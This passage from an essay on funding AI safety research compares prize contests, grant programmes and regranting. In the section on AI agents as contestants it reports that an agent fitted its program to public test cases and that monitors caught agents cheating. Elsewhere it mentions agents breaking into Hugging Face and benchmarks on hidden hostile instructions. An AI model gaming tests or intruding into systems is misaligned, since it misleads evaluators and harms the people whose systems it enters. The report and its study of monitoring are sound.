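The score prizes also gave entrants a reason not to share their methods. One participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all without a published explanation. The leading program's author had published nothing when the survey appeared. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), winners must release their code or lose the prize to the next team, so ARC will eventually see the best methods, but other entrants couldn't build on them during the contest.

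### How entrants got round the rules

Hilton and colleagues warned at the start that the program counting each entry's arithmetic was "definitely hackable". The version that AIcrowd released for Phase 1 did not count about forty operations that only moved data around, so an entrant could prepare a large table of answers and copy values out of it without raising the entry's count. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) says that many submissions exploited this, and the organisers closed the loophole in July.

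For another operation, multiplications counted against the allowance but the additions that went with them didn't, which roughly doubled the allowance. The entrant who found this reported it and didn't put forward the submission that used it. The top two programs in the public ranking disappeared from it after the rescore, and no published method could account for their accuracy. The organisers have given no public explanation that the survey could cite, so the entries may have involved cheating, a bug or something else.

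An entrant can also fit a program to the 50 networks behind the public scores. marius_binner, in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed to a submission that used identical amounts of computation on all the private networks but varying amounts on the public ones. An organiser replied that prizes would depend only on new, unseen networks. This is a strong defence against memorised answers, and an easy one, because a computer can generate as many random networks as the organisers want. It does not help when an operation is miscounted, because the error gives the same advantage on every network.

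For Phase 2, AIcrowd required entrants to do all their computation through the counting program and banned a long list of ways to bypass it. Automated checks run on every submission, AI agents may examine those the checks flag, and a person reviews any that remain unresolved. The organisers also give prizes of $500 to $5,000 for contributions that can include feedback on the rules and software, so they are partly paying people to find faults in their own measurement. Shortly before the deadline, they were still planning to fix reported faults and rescore the affected entries.

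Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026. The organisers hadn't announced the Phase 1 winners when Phase 2 opened, and an entrant wrote in a forum post that winners would be announced on 15 November. The public scores above are therefore provisional.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In ARC's contest, a computer can check in minutes whether a program works on today's random networks. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which opened in June 2022, was for evidence of a trend that depended partly on models that didn't exist yet. Sam Bowman was helping with this prize when he criticised the panel of the AI Alignment Awards.

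Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger, but entrants had to find tasks on which larger models did worse. Such tasks could reveal faults in how companies train models, and making the models larger would worsen those faults.

The organisers offered one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. Entrants submitted sets of at least 300 questions. The organisers ran the questions on several families of models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants couldn't use. This made it harder to win with questions that happened to confuse one company's models. A panel then assessed each task on six criteria:

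- how strongly performance fell with size
- whether it fell in different families of models
- how much the failure mattered
- how new or surprising it was
- how well the questions covered the claimed failure
- whether other people could reproduce the result

Accuracy was therefore measured, while importance and surprise were matters of opinion. The judges awarded eleven third prizes over two rounds, worth $55,000 in total. They decided that no task met the standard for a second or grand prize.

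In one winning task, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether somebody made the right decision. Suppose a man accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $500 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and he wins. He was still wrong to bet. The prompt first gives ten solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, so the model can learn the false rule that a decision is right if it turns out well. The larger models in the contest made this mistake more often.

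Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested the winning tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again in the largest ones, while on only four did it keep falling. The first version of their paper came out in November 2022, before the organisers announced the second round's winners. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also reversed the trend on hindsight neglect.

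The judges measured correctly, and performance did fall across the models they had. But a trend over existing models was weak evidence about the next generation, which arrived within months. The judges' high standard, which they had set for other reasons, limited the funder's spending on the six reversed tasks to $30,000. Giving each of them a second prize would have cost $120,000.

The prizes were still worthwhile despite the reversals. Smaller models did fail the tasks, many companies use smaller models, and Wei and colleagues needed the winning datasets to discover that the trends could reverse. A similar contest could pay $5,000 for a task immediately and the larger sum only if the trend holds in models released over the following year. Entrants would have some money to live on while the funder waited for the most important evidence.

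### Paying people to build tests

Other funders have offered prizes for the tests themselves. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench contest offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, and entries closed in February 2025. A panel awarded three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. One first prize went to Cybench, which measures how well AI agents solve computer security exercises. Another went to AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent that reads emails or web pages will obey hostile instructions hidden in them.

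The winners were not chosen by a numerical score, because there is no agreed way to measure a benchmark's quality. A funder can at least check later whether people use a benchmark. Anthropic has reported Cybench results for new models, and the American government's AI safety institute built on AgentDojo in its own tests of hostile instructions. But AgentDojo had already appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Its makers had academic reasons to build it even without a prize, so the prize was mainly recognition.

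In December 2023, METR, the nonprofit that times people on software tasks, offered a bounty for ideas, detailed specifications and fully tested versions of tasks for AI agents. It wanted tasks that would take a skilled professional more than two hours, ideally including some that would take more than twenty. Contributors risked much less than in a contest because they didn't have to beat anyone else and could earn something for an idea alone.

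A task is useful to METR only after people have tried it. For a suite of 189 tasks described in 2025, METR collected 563 attempts by people, which took more than 1,500 hours. If each hour cost $100, the attempts would have cost about $150,000, or roughly $800 per task. That doesn't include staff time to find instructions that mislead people or shortcuts that let an agent pass without doing the work. A funder who plans a bounty for test tasks should probably budget at least as much for checking them as for buying them.

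AI companies also pay outsiders who find flaws in their models' safeguards and report them privately.

Martian, a company that makes software for choosing between language models, announced a $1 million prize for interpretability research in late 2025, with a focus on models that write code. A goal as broad as understanding a model leaves much to the judges' discretion. ARC's contest is much narrower, but ARC still needed a panel to recognise the work it cared about most.

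### Authorship instead of money

AI Measurement Science (AIMS), a group at Stanford, opened a contest with no cash prizes in September 2026. Entrants to *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* submit a program that predicts whether a given AI system answered a given question correctly. The program receives descriptions of the system and the question, such as the model's name, its release date and the text of the task, but it can't run the system on the question. AIMS tests each program on up to 1,000 recorded answers that it has never released. If such predictions became accurate, evaluators could skip tests whose results they could predict.

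AIMS uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose an AI system has a 70% chance of getting a question right. A program that predicts 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Predicting 1 gives an expected score of 0.30, and predicting 0.5 always gives 0.25. The scoring formula therefore gives entrants a reason to state what they believe, whereas in ARC's contest the organisers have to stop entrants from understating their computation.

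Entrants might still look up the answers, because many companies publish test results. To prevent this, AIMS blocks web access except for calls to five AI companies' models, and it rejects programs that turn on those models' own web search. Its rules also forbid attempts to recover the hidden answers, and people review the top entries before AIMS confirms the ranking.

The best teams present their methods at a workshop and are individually named as authors on a paper about the contest. Every other team that submits an entry gets group authorship. Offering authorship costs AIMS almost nothing and should appeal to students, who need publications. But AIMS accepts a program of a few lines that predicts 0.5 every time as a complete, valid submission, so under the current rules a team could apparently earn authorship with it. AIMS approves each team's registration, which may discourage the laziest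 entries.

The contest page gives a deadline of 30 November 2026, but AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* (2026) gives 20 November, so the earlier date is safer for entrants. There are no results yet.

### Fit, gaming and checking

| Contest | How well the score fits the aim | Easiest way to game it | Main cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | Exact for random networks, unproven for trained ones | Use computation that the counter misses | Inspecting code and reading reports |
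| Inverse Scaling Prize | Good for existing models, poor for later ones | Search for wording that confuses the available models | Running many models and judging importance |
| SafeBench | Depends on the panel | Write for the judges | Expert reading |
| METR's task bounty | Good if the task resembles real work | Supply tasks that look long but have shortcuts | Paying people to attempt the tasks |
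| Stanford's prediction contest | Exact for benchmark answers, indirect for safety | Find recorded answers elsewhere | Reviewing the top programs |

The contests with the most exact scores are the least related to AI safety. ARC can measure error to a billionth because it chose networks that perform no useful task. METR's tasks are much closer to the work that people worry about AI systems doing, but METR has to pay people to check the quality of each one.

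Automatic scoring also takes more work than it seems to. ARC's scoring formula fits on one line, but AIcrowd has repeatedly repaired the program that counts computation. The judges still have to read technical reports for the algorithmic prize, and they plan to look at roughly the top ten submissions. One report ran to 82 pages and another came with a 115-page appendix. In the discussion of *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, someone who seems to be an organiser asked entrants to add a human touch, partly to make the reports easier for reviewers to read.

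### AI agents as contestants

Many of those reports are long because AI models helped to write them. Hilton and colleagues encouraged entrants to use language models freely and wanted to see how much progress this would bring. The entrant who submitted the 82-page report says that he used billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and didn't edit a line of code himself. Another team listed Claude Opus 5 as an author. A third entrant wrote on the forum that his AI tools had done most of the work and that he had been of little use. The survey of entries, itself written with AI help, found only one set of notes whose author reported writing them without a language model.

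This is good evidence that agents now do much of the work in such contests. It doesn't show that an agent could enter and win alone, since people chose the directions and decided what to submit. The people who publish reports also may not be typical. In computer security, though, an agent built by the company XBOW reached the top of the American ranking in 2025 on HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of security flaws.

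Agents cheat in contests too. One entrant in ARC's challenge found that GPT-5.5 had fitted a program to the public test cases, and learned this only because a second model was auditing the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's monitor caught agents cheating in similar ways with no prize at stake, so organizers who pay for scores should expect more of it.

Cheaper labour increases the number of entrants. Suppose that entrants to ARC's second phase have equal chances at the $80,000 in score prizes, and that people keep entering until their average winnings equal their costs. If a serious entry takes $10,000 worth of a researcher's time, eight people will enter. If an agent can produce one for $500, 160 will. If each entry needs two hours of expert checking at $150 an hour, the total cost of checking rises from $2,400 to $48,000.

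This already seems to be happening, judging by the numbers from Phase 1. The survey compared 147 entries on the public ranking before and after the rescore. The $50,000 prize fund comes to about $340 per entry, similar to the early rounds of the AI Alignment Prize. But that prize mostly received essays, while these entries were working programs that often followed weeks of experiments.

A large number of entries may also contain fewer new ideas than the count suggests. Four teams separately built the same set of 66,048 inputs. Entrants may converge partly because they consult the same AI models, according to the 82-page report. Extra teams were useful in the earlier example with sixteen teams and a $1 million prize because their attempts were independent. If 160 entrants ask two or three models for ideas, the funder may be paying to check the same few attempts many times.

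Funders can respond by checking only the highest-scoring entries, as ARC intends to. This keeps costs down if the score is sound, but if the score has a loophole, the top ten may consist of programs that exploit it. Limiting entries also helps. AIcrowd reduced the daily limit from 50 entries per team to 10 for Phase 2.

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, went further and ended their bounty for security flaws in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, blamed the large number of poor reports, many of them written by AI. Each one took almost no effort to send, but a volunteer had to spend time finding out it was wrong. A bounty for flaws in safety research would have the same problem unless an automatic test could reject most of the bad reports or senders had to pay a small deposit.

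When entries cost less to produce, funders can also offer smaller prizes for a better score. A funder with enough computing power might not need a contest, since it could run the agents itself and keep the prize money. Outsiders would then be most useful for ideas that the agents don't have and for finding faults in the measurement. ARC's main prizes still offer more for scores than for ideas, with $80,000 for scores in Phase 2 and $20,000 for the best idea.

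## Programme records: grants for AI safety research

Unlike contest judges, who assess ideas that entrants have already tried, grantmakers have to choose among ideas that nobody has tried yet. On 30 July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) invited researchers from any country to propose such ideas to the Alignment Project, which offered just over £15 million in funding. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million.

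### How the Alignment Project chose

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one applicant in thirteen. It rejected about seven in eight applicants before the shortlist and funded most of the rest. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

Applicants had little space to make their case for the shortlist. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words on the problem and the proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier research. AISI assessed these forms on five criteria:

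- relevance to AISI's research priorities
- feasibility, meaning clear objectives and a realistic plan
- innovation that goes beyond incremental improvement
- actionability, meaning tangible outputs and a plan for putting them to use
- a team with the expertise, track record and budget to deliver

The guidance gives no weights for the criteria, and some of them conflict. A strange new idea in mathematics may score well on innovation but poorly on feasibility and actionability.

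AISI planned to do this sorting in a week, from the 10 September deadline to 17 September. Reading 800 forms once, at 20 minutes each, would take 267 hours, or a week's work for about seven people. The sorting may have taken longer than planned. The NeurIPS reviewers struggled to pick out the best work even with whole papers to read, so a cut this deep probably removed some excellent projects too.

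Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor assigned by AISI. According to AISI's *How to apply*, a panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment. This is sensible because a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal will probably want it to win. Each organisation that funded the project could also score applications by its own criteria.

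Some of the winners had made their reputations outside AI safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what developers might make a system forget. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

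Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. He may have had no part in the decision, but AISI's guidance for applicants doesn't cover what board members do when their own organisations apply.

### Seven months from call to award

AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. DSIT, the government department that AISI belongs to, announced them publicly on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was 205 days after the call and three months after the last planned date, although successful applicants may have heard privately before then.

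Payment comes even later, because AISI pays monthly in arrears, after it has received reports on milestones. It makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A project that started at the time of the announcement would have received its first payment about eight months after the call. A university can easily cover a month of salaries, but Lena couldn't. She would also need a host, because only academic institutions, nonprofits and companies are eligible under the guidance.

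This arrangement protects public money from people who take a grant and do nothing, but like other milestone payments it favours safe ideas.

AISI and DSIT both said in February that a second round would open in summer 2026, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason there. Nobody lost promised money, but a rejected applicant who had spent the spring revising a proposal had no second round to enter. Universities will also hesitate to build a research group around a fund that may not open again.

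AISI's Challenge Fund, described in its *Grants*, offers up to £200,000 and is meant to be quicker. It aims to shortlist within two to four weeks, allow about two weeks for the full application and decide within another four, for a total of eight to ten weeks. The fund also asks for research that would not happen without its money. This is the right test of counterfactual value, but all applicants have an obvious reason to claim that theirs qualifies.

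### Resolution: $160 million in six weeks

Coefficient Giving awarded a far larger sum in much less time. In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit started the month before, announced a $160 million grant, more than four times the whole Alignment Project's funding. Geoffrey Irving leads the organisation, which uses AI agents to speed up research on the theory of alignment. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

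Coefficient Giving calls this its largest AI safety grant. It says that it wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction in a team, and that most of its grants of more than $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, making the same point. From these statements, an outsider can learn why the funder makes large grants, but not what persuaded it that Resolution's research would work.

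Resolution received $108 million outright at the start. The other $52 million depends on a combination of how well it hires and how much computing it needs. These milestones concern Resolution's ability to grow rather than what its research finds. In the Apollo author's proposal, by contrast, a team would get its $108 million only after passing two tests of its results.

The design therefore protects Coefficient well if Resolution can't find enough good people, as happens to many new organisations, because Coefficient can then keep up to a third of the money. The conditions won't help if Resolution hires a hundred excellent researchers who spend three years on the wrong theory.

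Because the conditions leave out research results, Resolution has some of the freedom to fail that the Hughes medical investigators had. Hiring and computing needs are also easy to check. But they can also have a Goodhart effect, since Resolution gets more money if it hires quickly and finds uses for more chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that within a couple of months Resolution had merged with Timaeus, another alignment group, and was approaching 30 staff. At 30 people, the unconditional money comes to $3.6 million per person.

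### What $135,000 bought

In one project that gives an idea of what Resolution can buy with this money, a single researcher and a group of AI agents translated Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities into the proof-checking language Lean (Clark 2026, *Import AI 478*). Roughly, the theorem is that a shape defined by polynomial equations has a smooth version that differs from it only around its corners and self-crossings. Researchers in singular learning theory use this result to study how a neural network's training affects what it learns.

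The researcher first worked with agents on two plans, a short one for people to read and a 112-page one that broke the proof into small steps. A coordinating agent then started other agents, which did the mathematics on paper, wrote the Lean code and checked that the work stayed on track. After about a week they had produced roughly 600,000 lines of code. The agents' use of AI models cost an estimated $135,000, which doesn't include the researcher's salary or the earlier projects in which Resolution learned how to run the agents.

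That is a little more than Lena needs for a year. The grant would pay for nearly 1,200 such projects, so Resolution is more likely to run short of good problems than of computing.

The value of this project is harder to judge. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, so the useful product is a library that agents can build on. Resolution says it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory, and it hopes a better theory will let it shape how models learn. Clark reports no test of whether this work makes a trained model safer. The project is only a week old, so this is not a criticism, but it means Coefficient has no measure of the work's value, even though it has an exact record of what its money produced.

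### A fund that the AI companies started

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over.

Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a second group of 11 projects, which were chosen from more than 100 proposals and share more than $5 million. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024, so the process took at least six months, and the fund changed hands during that time. The Forum describes the review as rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

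Several of the 11 projects test the kind of product the donors sell. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the University of Illinois is measuring how well agents carry out cyberattacks. A finding that embarrassed a donor would still be useful to everyone else. While Meridian ran the fund, the companies could at least say that someone else managed the money. They could restore some of that independence by publishing the names of outside reviewers and promising to let grantees publish whatever they find.

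OpenAI has answered the same worry about the Alignment Project, to which it gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company saying that its money does not "influence the existing process" and only pays for more of the projects AISI has vetted. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the contribution. The reply is credible for OpenAI, because it joined after the application deadline. But AISI's rule that each funder may apply its own criteria covered the original backers, including Anthropic.

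OpenAI also argues that outside teams should pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, and that alignment needs research that would still matter if today's dominant methods fail. This is a good reason for a company to fund outsiders, and companies that create a risk should arguably help pay to reduce it. But a donor can bias research through the topics it funds, even if it never interferes with the results. Work in game theory and computational complexity, two of the Alignment Project's fields, is unlikely to produce findings that embarrass anyone. The conflict of interest matters much more for tests of products already on sale, which makes those tests better candidates for funding from governments and from donors who don't own shares in AI companies.

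### Small grants from fund managers

The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, and it used to publish unusually detailed accounts of them. Bergal and colleagues reported that between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid about $12 million in 327 grants, an average of roughly $37,000. It funded 37% of applicants, five times the Alignment Project's rate. Excluding applicants it rejected as clearly unsuitable, it funded half. The median response time was 29 days.

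One fund manager typically investigated each grant and wrote up the reasons, even as applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and it put on hold the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that had passed its standard. Quick approval is of little use to applicants who then have to wait for the next fundraising drive. In 2026 Manifund warned applicants that the fund was in a transitional period and might pay late.

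The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors, relies on a temporary panel instead. Each evaluator estimates how valuable the first sum given to an organisation would be, and how quickly further money would become less useful. For example, an evaluator might think that a group's first $100,000 would do a great deal of good and the next $400,000 very little. Software turns these estimates into a proposed allocation, and the donors decide how much weight each evaluator gets. A project can therefore win a large grant because one evaluator rates it highly, even if the others are lukewarm. This helps unusual ideas, but it also makes it easier for one overconfident evaluator to get a harmful project funded.

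Such a round takes months. For applicants who can't wait, the fund has speculation grants, which chosen individuals can make quickly from small budgets of their own.

### Regranting in practice

Manifund says it modelled its regranting programme partly on those speculation grants and on a similar scheme at the FTX Future Fund. It gives experts, called regrantors, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Each regrantor can recommend a grant without asking the others, and Manifund reviews the recommendation and pays. Manifund says that when necessary the money can reach a recipient less than a week after the recommendation. That week excludes the time the regrantor takes to decide, so it isn't comparable with the Long-Term Future Fund's 29 days.

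Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants totalling $5.1 million by July 2026, an average of about $15,000. In the latest year, eight projects received more than half of the money. Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors. One of them, Neel Nanda, had asked it to apply and gave $200,000. Regrantors publish their reasons, and some note their ties to the recipient. Some of the grants seem unrelated to AI safety research, including $20,000 for a YouTube channel about progress studies and $8,000 for videos on free speech in Britain.

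Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Suppose a professional has $20 million to give away. She funds her best ideas first, so her last grants go to proposals she finds merely acceptable. A researcher with a $100,000 budget funds only his two or three best ideas, and he may know people she has never met. The argument fails if she has already seen and rejected his best ideas.

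In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker, an early regrantor, describes looking for grants that other funders would miss because they were too small, too political or for people who didn't know they could ask for funding. He was wary of grants that required him to choose between research agendas. So regranting, at least as he practised it, mostly helps funders find people. It does less to help them decide which approach to alignment deserves the money, the judgement they find hardest.

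### Manifund's review of its own grants

In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Jesse Richardson, a new member of Manifund's staff, looked back at six grants. He calls his opinions low-confidence, but he identifies people by name, which is rare.

Richardson's best example is Timaeus, the group that later merged with Resolution. In 2023 four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues to find out whether singular learning theory could help people understand how neural networks develop. Evan Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored Hoogland and so knew more about him than most funders could. It was the group's first research money, and Hoogland says it let them start months earlier and helped persuade later funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then gave $500,000. Richardson thinks the group would probably have found that money anyway, so the regrant's counterfactual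 value is a few months of earlier work and some security.

He also praises a $37,000 grant for ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did. A $9,000 grant for a survey of AI safety research had a mixed result, because the survey appeared as planned but drew less attention than the previous year's. Nanda, who had helped to fund it, was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson was.

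The other three grants weren't failures. Richardson objects that they were a poor use of this particular programme.

| Grant | Richardson's concern | Reply or later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark | Outsiders couldn't assess it, Epoch had other funders, and the benchmark might speed up AI capabilities | The regrantor said that Epoch's other money wasn't for this project |
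| $250,000 to a publication from the Center for AI Safety | The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, ran the center | Hendrycks said it was too early to judge, and offered an older grant as a fairer test |
| $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group | Its inexperienced leaders might be expanding too fast | The regrantor, Adam Gleave, said that few such groups had any influence in the EU and that SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money |

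Hendrycks's reply has held up fairly well. The older grant was $190,000 for a set of 3,600 questions about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. In 2026 Manifund listed it among its best grants, because researchers who try to make models forget such knowledge now use the questions as their standard test. A regrantor may know work close to his own better than anyone, but a donor who trusts Hendrycks's organisation can give to it directly.

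Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, saw warning signs when a single, very busy regrantor made a large grant to an organisation that already had plenty of money, though he added that each of these things can be fine. He also described a "game of chicken" in which every regrantor thought a group such as Timaeus was obviously good, but each waited for somebody else to spend their budget on it. Individual budgets don't speed up decisions when regrantors wait for each other in this way.

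Manifund's 2026 account, written to raise money, is much more confident. Manifund values the $143,000 for Timaeus as if it were an investor's stake in a start-up, with Resolution's $160 million grant setting the later price. On this basis the stake grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the entire $5.2 million regranting budget up to then.

This calculation is weak evidence. An investor's stake is worth $7.6 million if somebody will buy it at that price, but Coefficient bought nothing it can resell. It gave the same people a larger sum after a six-week process, and nobody yet knows whether that money was well spent. Manifund also picked its examples after the fact from more than 300 grants, with the help of a ranking by Claude. It defends this by arguing that a few great successes can justify a programme, which is true if the successes are real and the programme caused them.

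### Do quick decisions cost anything?

| Programme | Typical grant | Speed | Who decides | Later evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £450,000 | 163 days from deadline to announcement | Independent panel and the funders | A final report that AISI reviews |
| Coefficient's grant to Resolution | $160 million | Six weeks | Foundation staff | Conditions on hiring and computing |
| AI Safety Fund | About $450,000 | At least six months from call to announcement | Unnamed reviewers | Unclear |
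| Long-Term Future Fund | $37,000 | 29 days (median) | Fund managers | Managers' notes on some grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Up to $500,000 or more | Months, or less for speculation grants | Evaluators and donors | Unclear |
| Manifund | $15,000 | Under a week after a recommendation, at best | One regrantor, after a check | Two reviews by staff |

The slow programmes hold open calls with a single deadline and bring several funders together, while the fast ones let a few people act on what they already know. The amount of money doesn't explain the difference in speed, since Coefficient decided on $160 million in about a quarter of the time AISI took to decide on grants averaging £450,000.

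AISI's defenders could reasonably reply that an open call finds people nobody in the field has met, and that taxpayers are entitled to a fair procedure. Manifund acknowledges that larger funders, though slower, have far more money and are better placed to support an organisation's yearly plans. But an open call could still be quicker. AISI's timetable allowed at most 70 days from deadline to decision. If AISI had kept to it, researchers could have started up to three months earlier.

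None of these records shows whether the quick decisions were worse. Coefficient has shortened its investigations while its grants have grown, so it will eventually be able to compare quick grants with its older, slower ones.

### Few funders, and where their money comes from

Much of this money comes from a few people. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked for Open Philanthropy. If both funders turned down an applicant, their decisions were therefore not fully independent. The fund set out to become more independent, and Open Philanthropy helped by giving it $2 for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

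Resolution says Coefficient will be its only funder at first, and it hopes to attract others once it has shown some success. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood is one of the groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

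A single patient funder lets researchers get more done because they don't have to write ten proposals a year, but the field may neglect whatever that funder overlooks. Regranting helps a little. Thomas Larsen, a regrantor who gave to the company that runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that the company couldn't get money from many of the usual sources.

New donors will not necessarily bring independence either. Stan writes that the next wave of money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings, and Resolution also expects a great deal of money from Anthropic's shareholders and the OpenAI Foundation. If donors' wealth consists of shares in AI companies, a nonprofit that exposes a serious fault may make its own funders poorer. One report will rarely move a share price far, so the more likely problem is that a grantmaker will quietly prefer applicants who are unlikely to cause trouble.

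Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backers, moved their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They can no longer become richer through Anthropic's success, but their giving can still grow with it, so the move reduced the conflict without removing it. They own no stake in OpenAI.

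### Track records as a substitute for judgement

All these funders rely on reputation. AISI asks for five earlier results. Coefficient backed Irving's team before it had done anything under its new name. At the Long-Term Future Fund, Bergal approved $23,544 for a podcast about AI risk without looking closely at the listener survey in the application, because she had heard several episodes and already expected to fund it.

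Funders have good reason to consider an applicant's track record. Someone who has done good work before is more likely to do it again, and a funder who can't follow the mathematics has little else to go on. Li and Agha's results for American medical grants suggest that reading the proposal still adds information beyond the track record. It may add less in alignment theory, where few people can understand the proposals.

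Oliver Habryka's support for Alexander Turner at the Long-Term Future Fund shows how a funder can use a track record without just rewarding people they agree with. Habryka doubted Turner's line of research, but Turner kept producing more insight from it than Habryka had expected. Habryka argued that funders should encourage work that proves them partly wrong more than work whose effects they were already sure of. A funder can apply this rule only if they have written down what they expected.

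Small funders can support newcomers who have no record to show, which large funders can't do. Manifund's regrantors gave Neuronpedia, a website for examining the inner workings of AI models, its first funding, a grant of $2,500. Developers at DeepMind and Anthropic now use the site. The regrantors also gave Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, and he went on to found an organisation that has raised more than $2 million. Howell found the same pattern among small energy companies. Manifund chose these examples because they turned out well, but the grants were so small that the programme wouldn't need many such successes to be worthwhile.

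### Who checks afterwards

Even funders that review their past grants mostly ask the people who made the decision. Linchuan Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $200,000 in 2022 for the founders of Manifold, the prediction market site. He felt shaky about the grant then, very good about it later, and confused again by June 2023, although the team was doing at least as well as he had expected. Interest rates had risen, FTX had collapsed, and $200,000 had become much more valuable to the remaining funds. His candid account shows that a grant's value in hindsight can change for reasons unrelated to the project.

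Some funders act before there are any results. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, the company gave two regrantors an extra $50,000 each within about a month of starting, in recognition of their excellent grants. At that point, it could only know that the grants looked excellent. Both regrantors later turned out to have helped start Timaeus, but Manifund could easily have rewarded two people who chose good proposals that then failed through bad luck.

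Privacy also limits what outsiders can learn. Fifty-two of the Long-Term Future Fund's recipients asked it not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.4 million. They may have had good reasons, such as not wanting an employer to know they were thinking of leaving.

The Alignment Project will require a final report from every grantee, which its staff will check against the agreed outcomes. This should show which grantees delivered what they promised, but it can't show whether the promised work was worth £450,000 or whether the researchers would have done it anyway.

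AISI could find out more at little cost, because it has a list of 41 shortlisted projects that it turned down. In 2028 it could ask what became of them and compare them with the 60 it funded, preferably focusing on proposals that only just passed or failed. If about half of all the projects led to something that other researchers use, a difference of less than 20 percentage points between the two groups' success rates could easily be chance, because the groups are small. The comparison could still reveal a large effect, and if the rejected projects did equally well, AISI would have a reason to rethink its panel or the amount it spends on choosing.

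## Trials of paying for finished work and of impact certificates

Manifund's founders set it up to run markets in impact certificates, though it is now known for regranting. In these markets, investors buy shares in any retroactive payment a project might receive. Manifund tried five such markets in 2023 and 2024. The sums were small, and the organisers were unusually frank about what went wrong.

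### Eighteen forecasting projects

The first market opened in March 2023 with only one committed buyer, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He promised to spend at least $20,000 on forecasting projects that had turned out well after six months. Founders named the smallest sum they needed, and an auction set the price of their shares. Only accredited investors, whom American law considers rich enough to take the risk, could buy shares. They put $33,220 into 18 projects.

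Five judges, including Alexander, then valued each project, and he paid the median valuation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, the medians totalled $21,125 and only one project made a profit. The organisers thought the medians undervalued two other projects and raised the total to $31,125. That was still less than investors had put in, and part of it went to founders who had kept shares.

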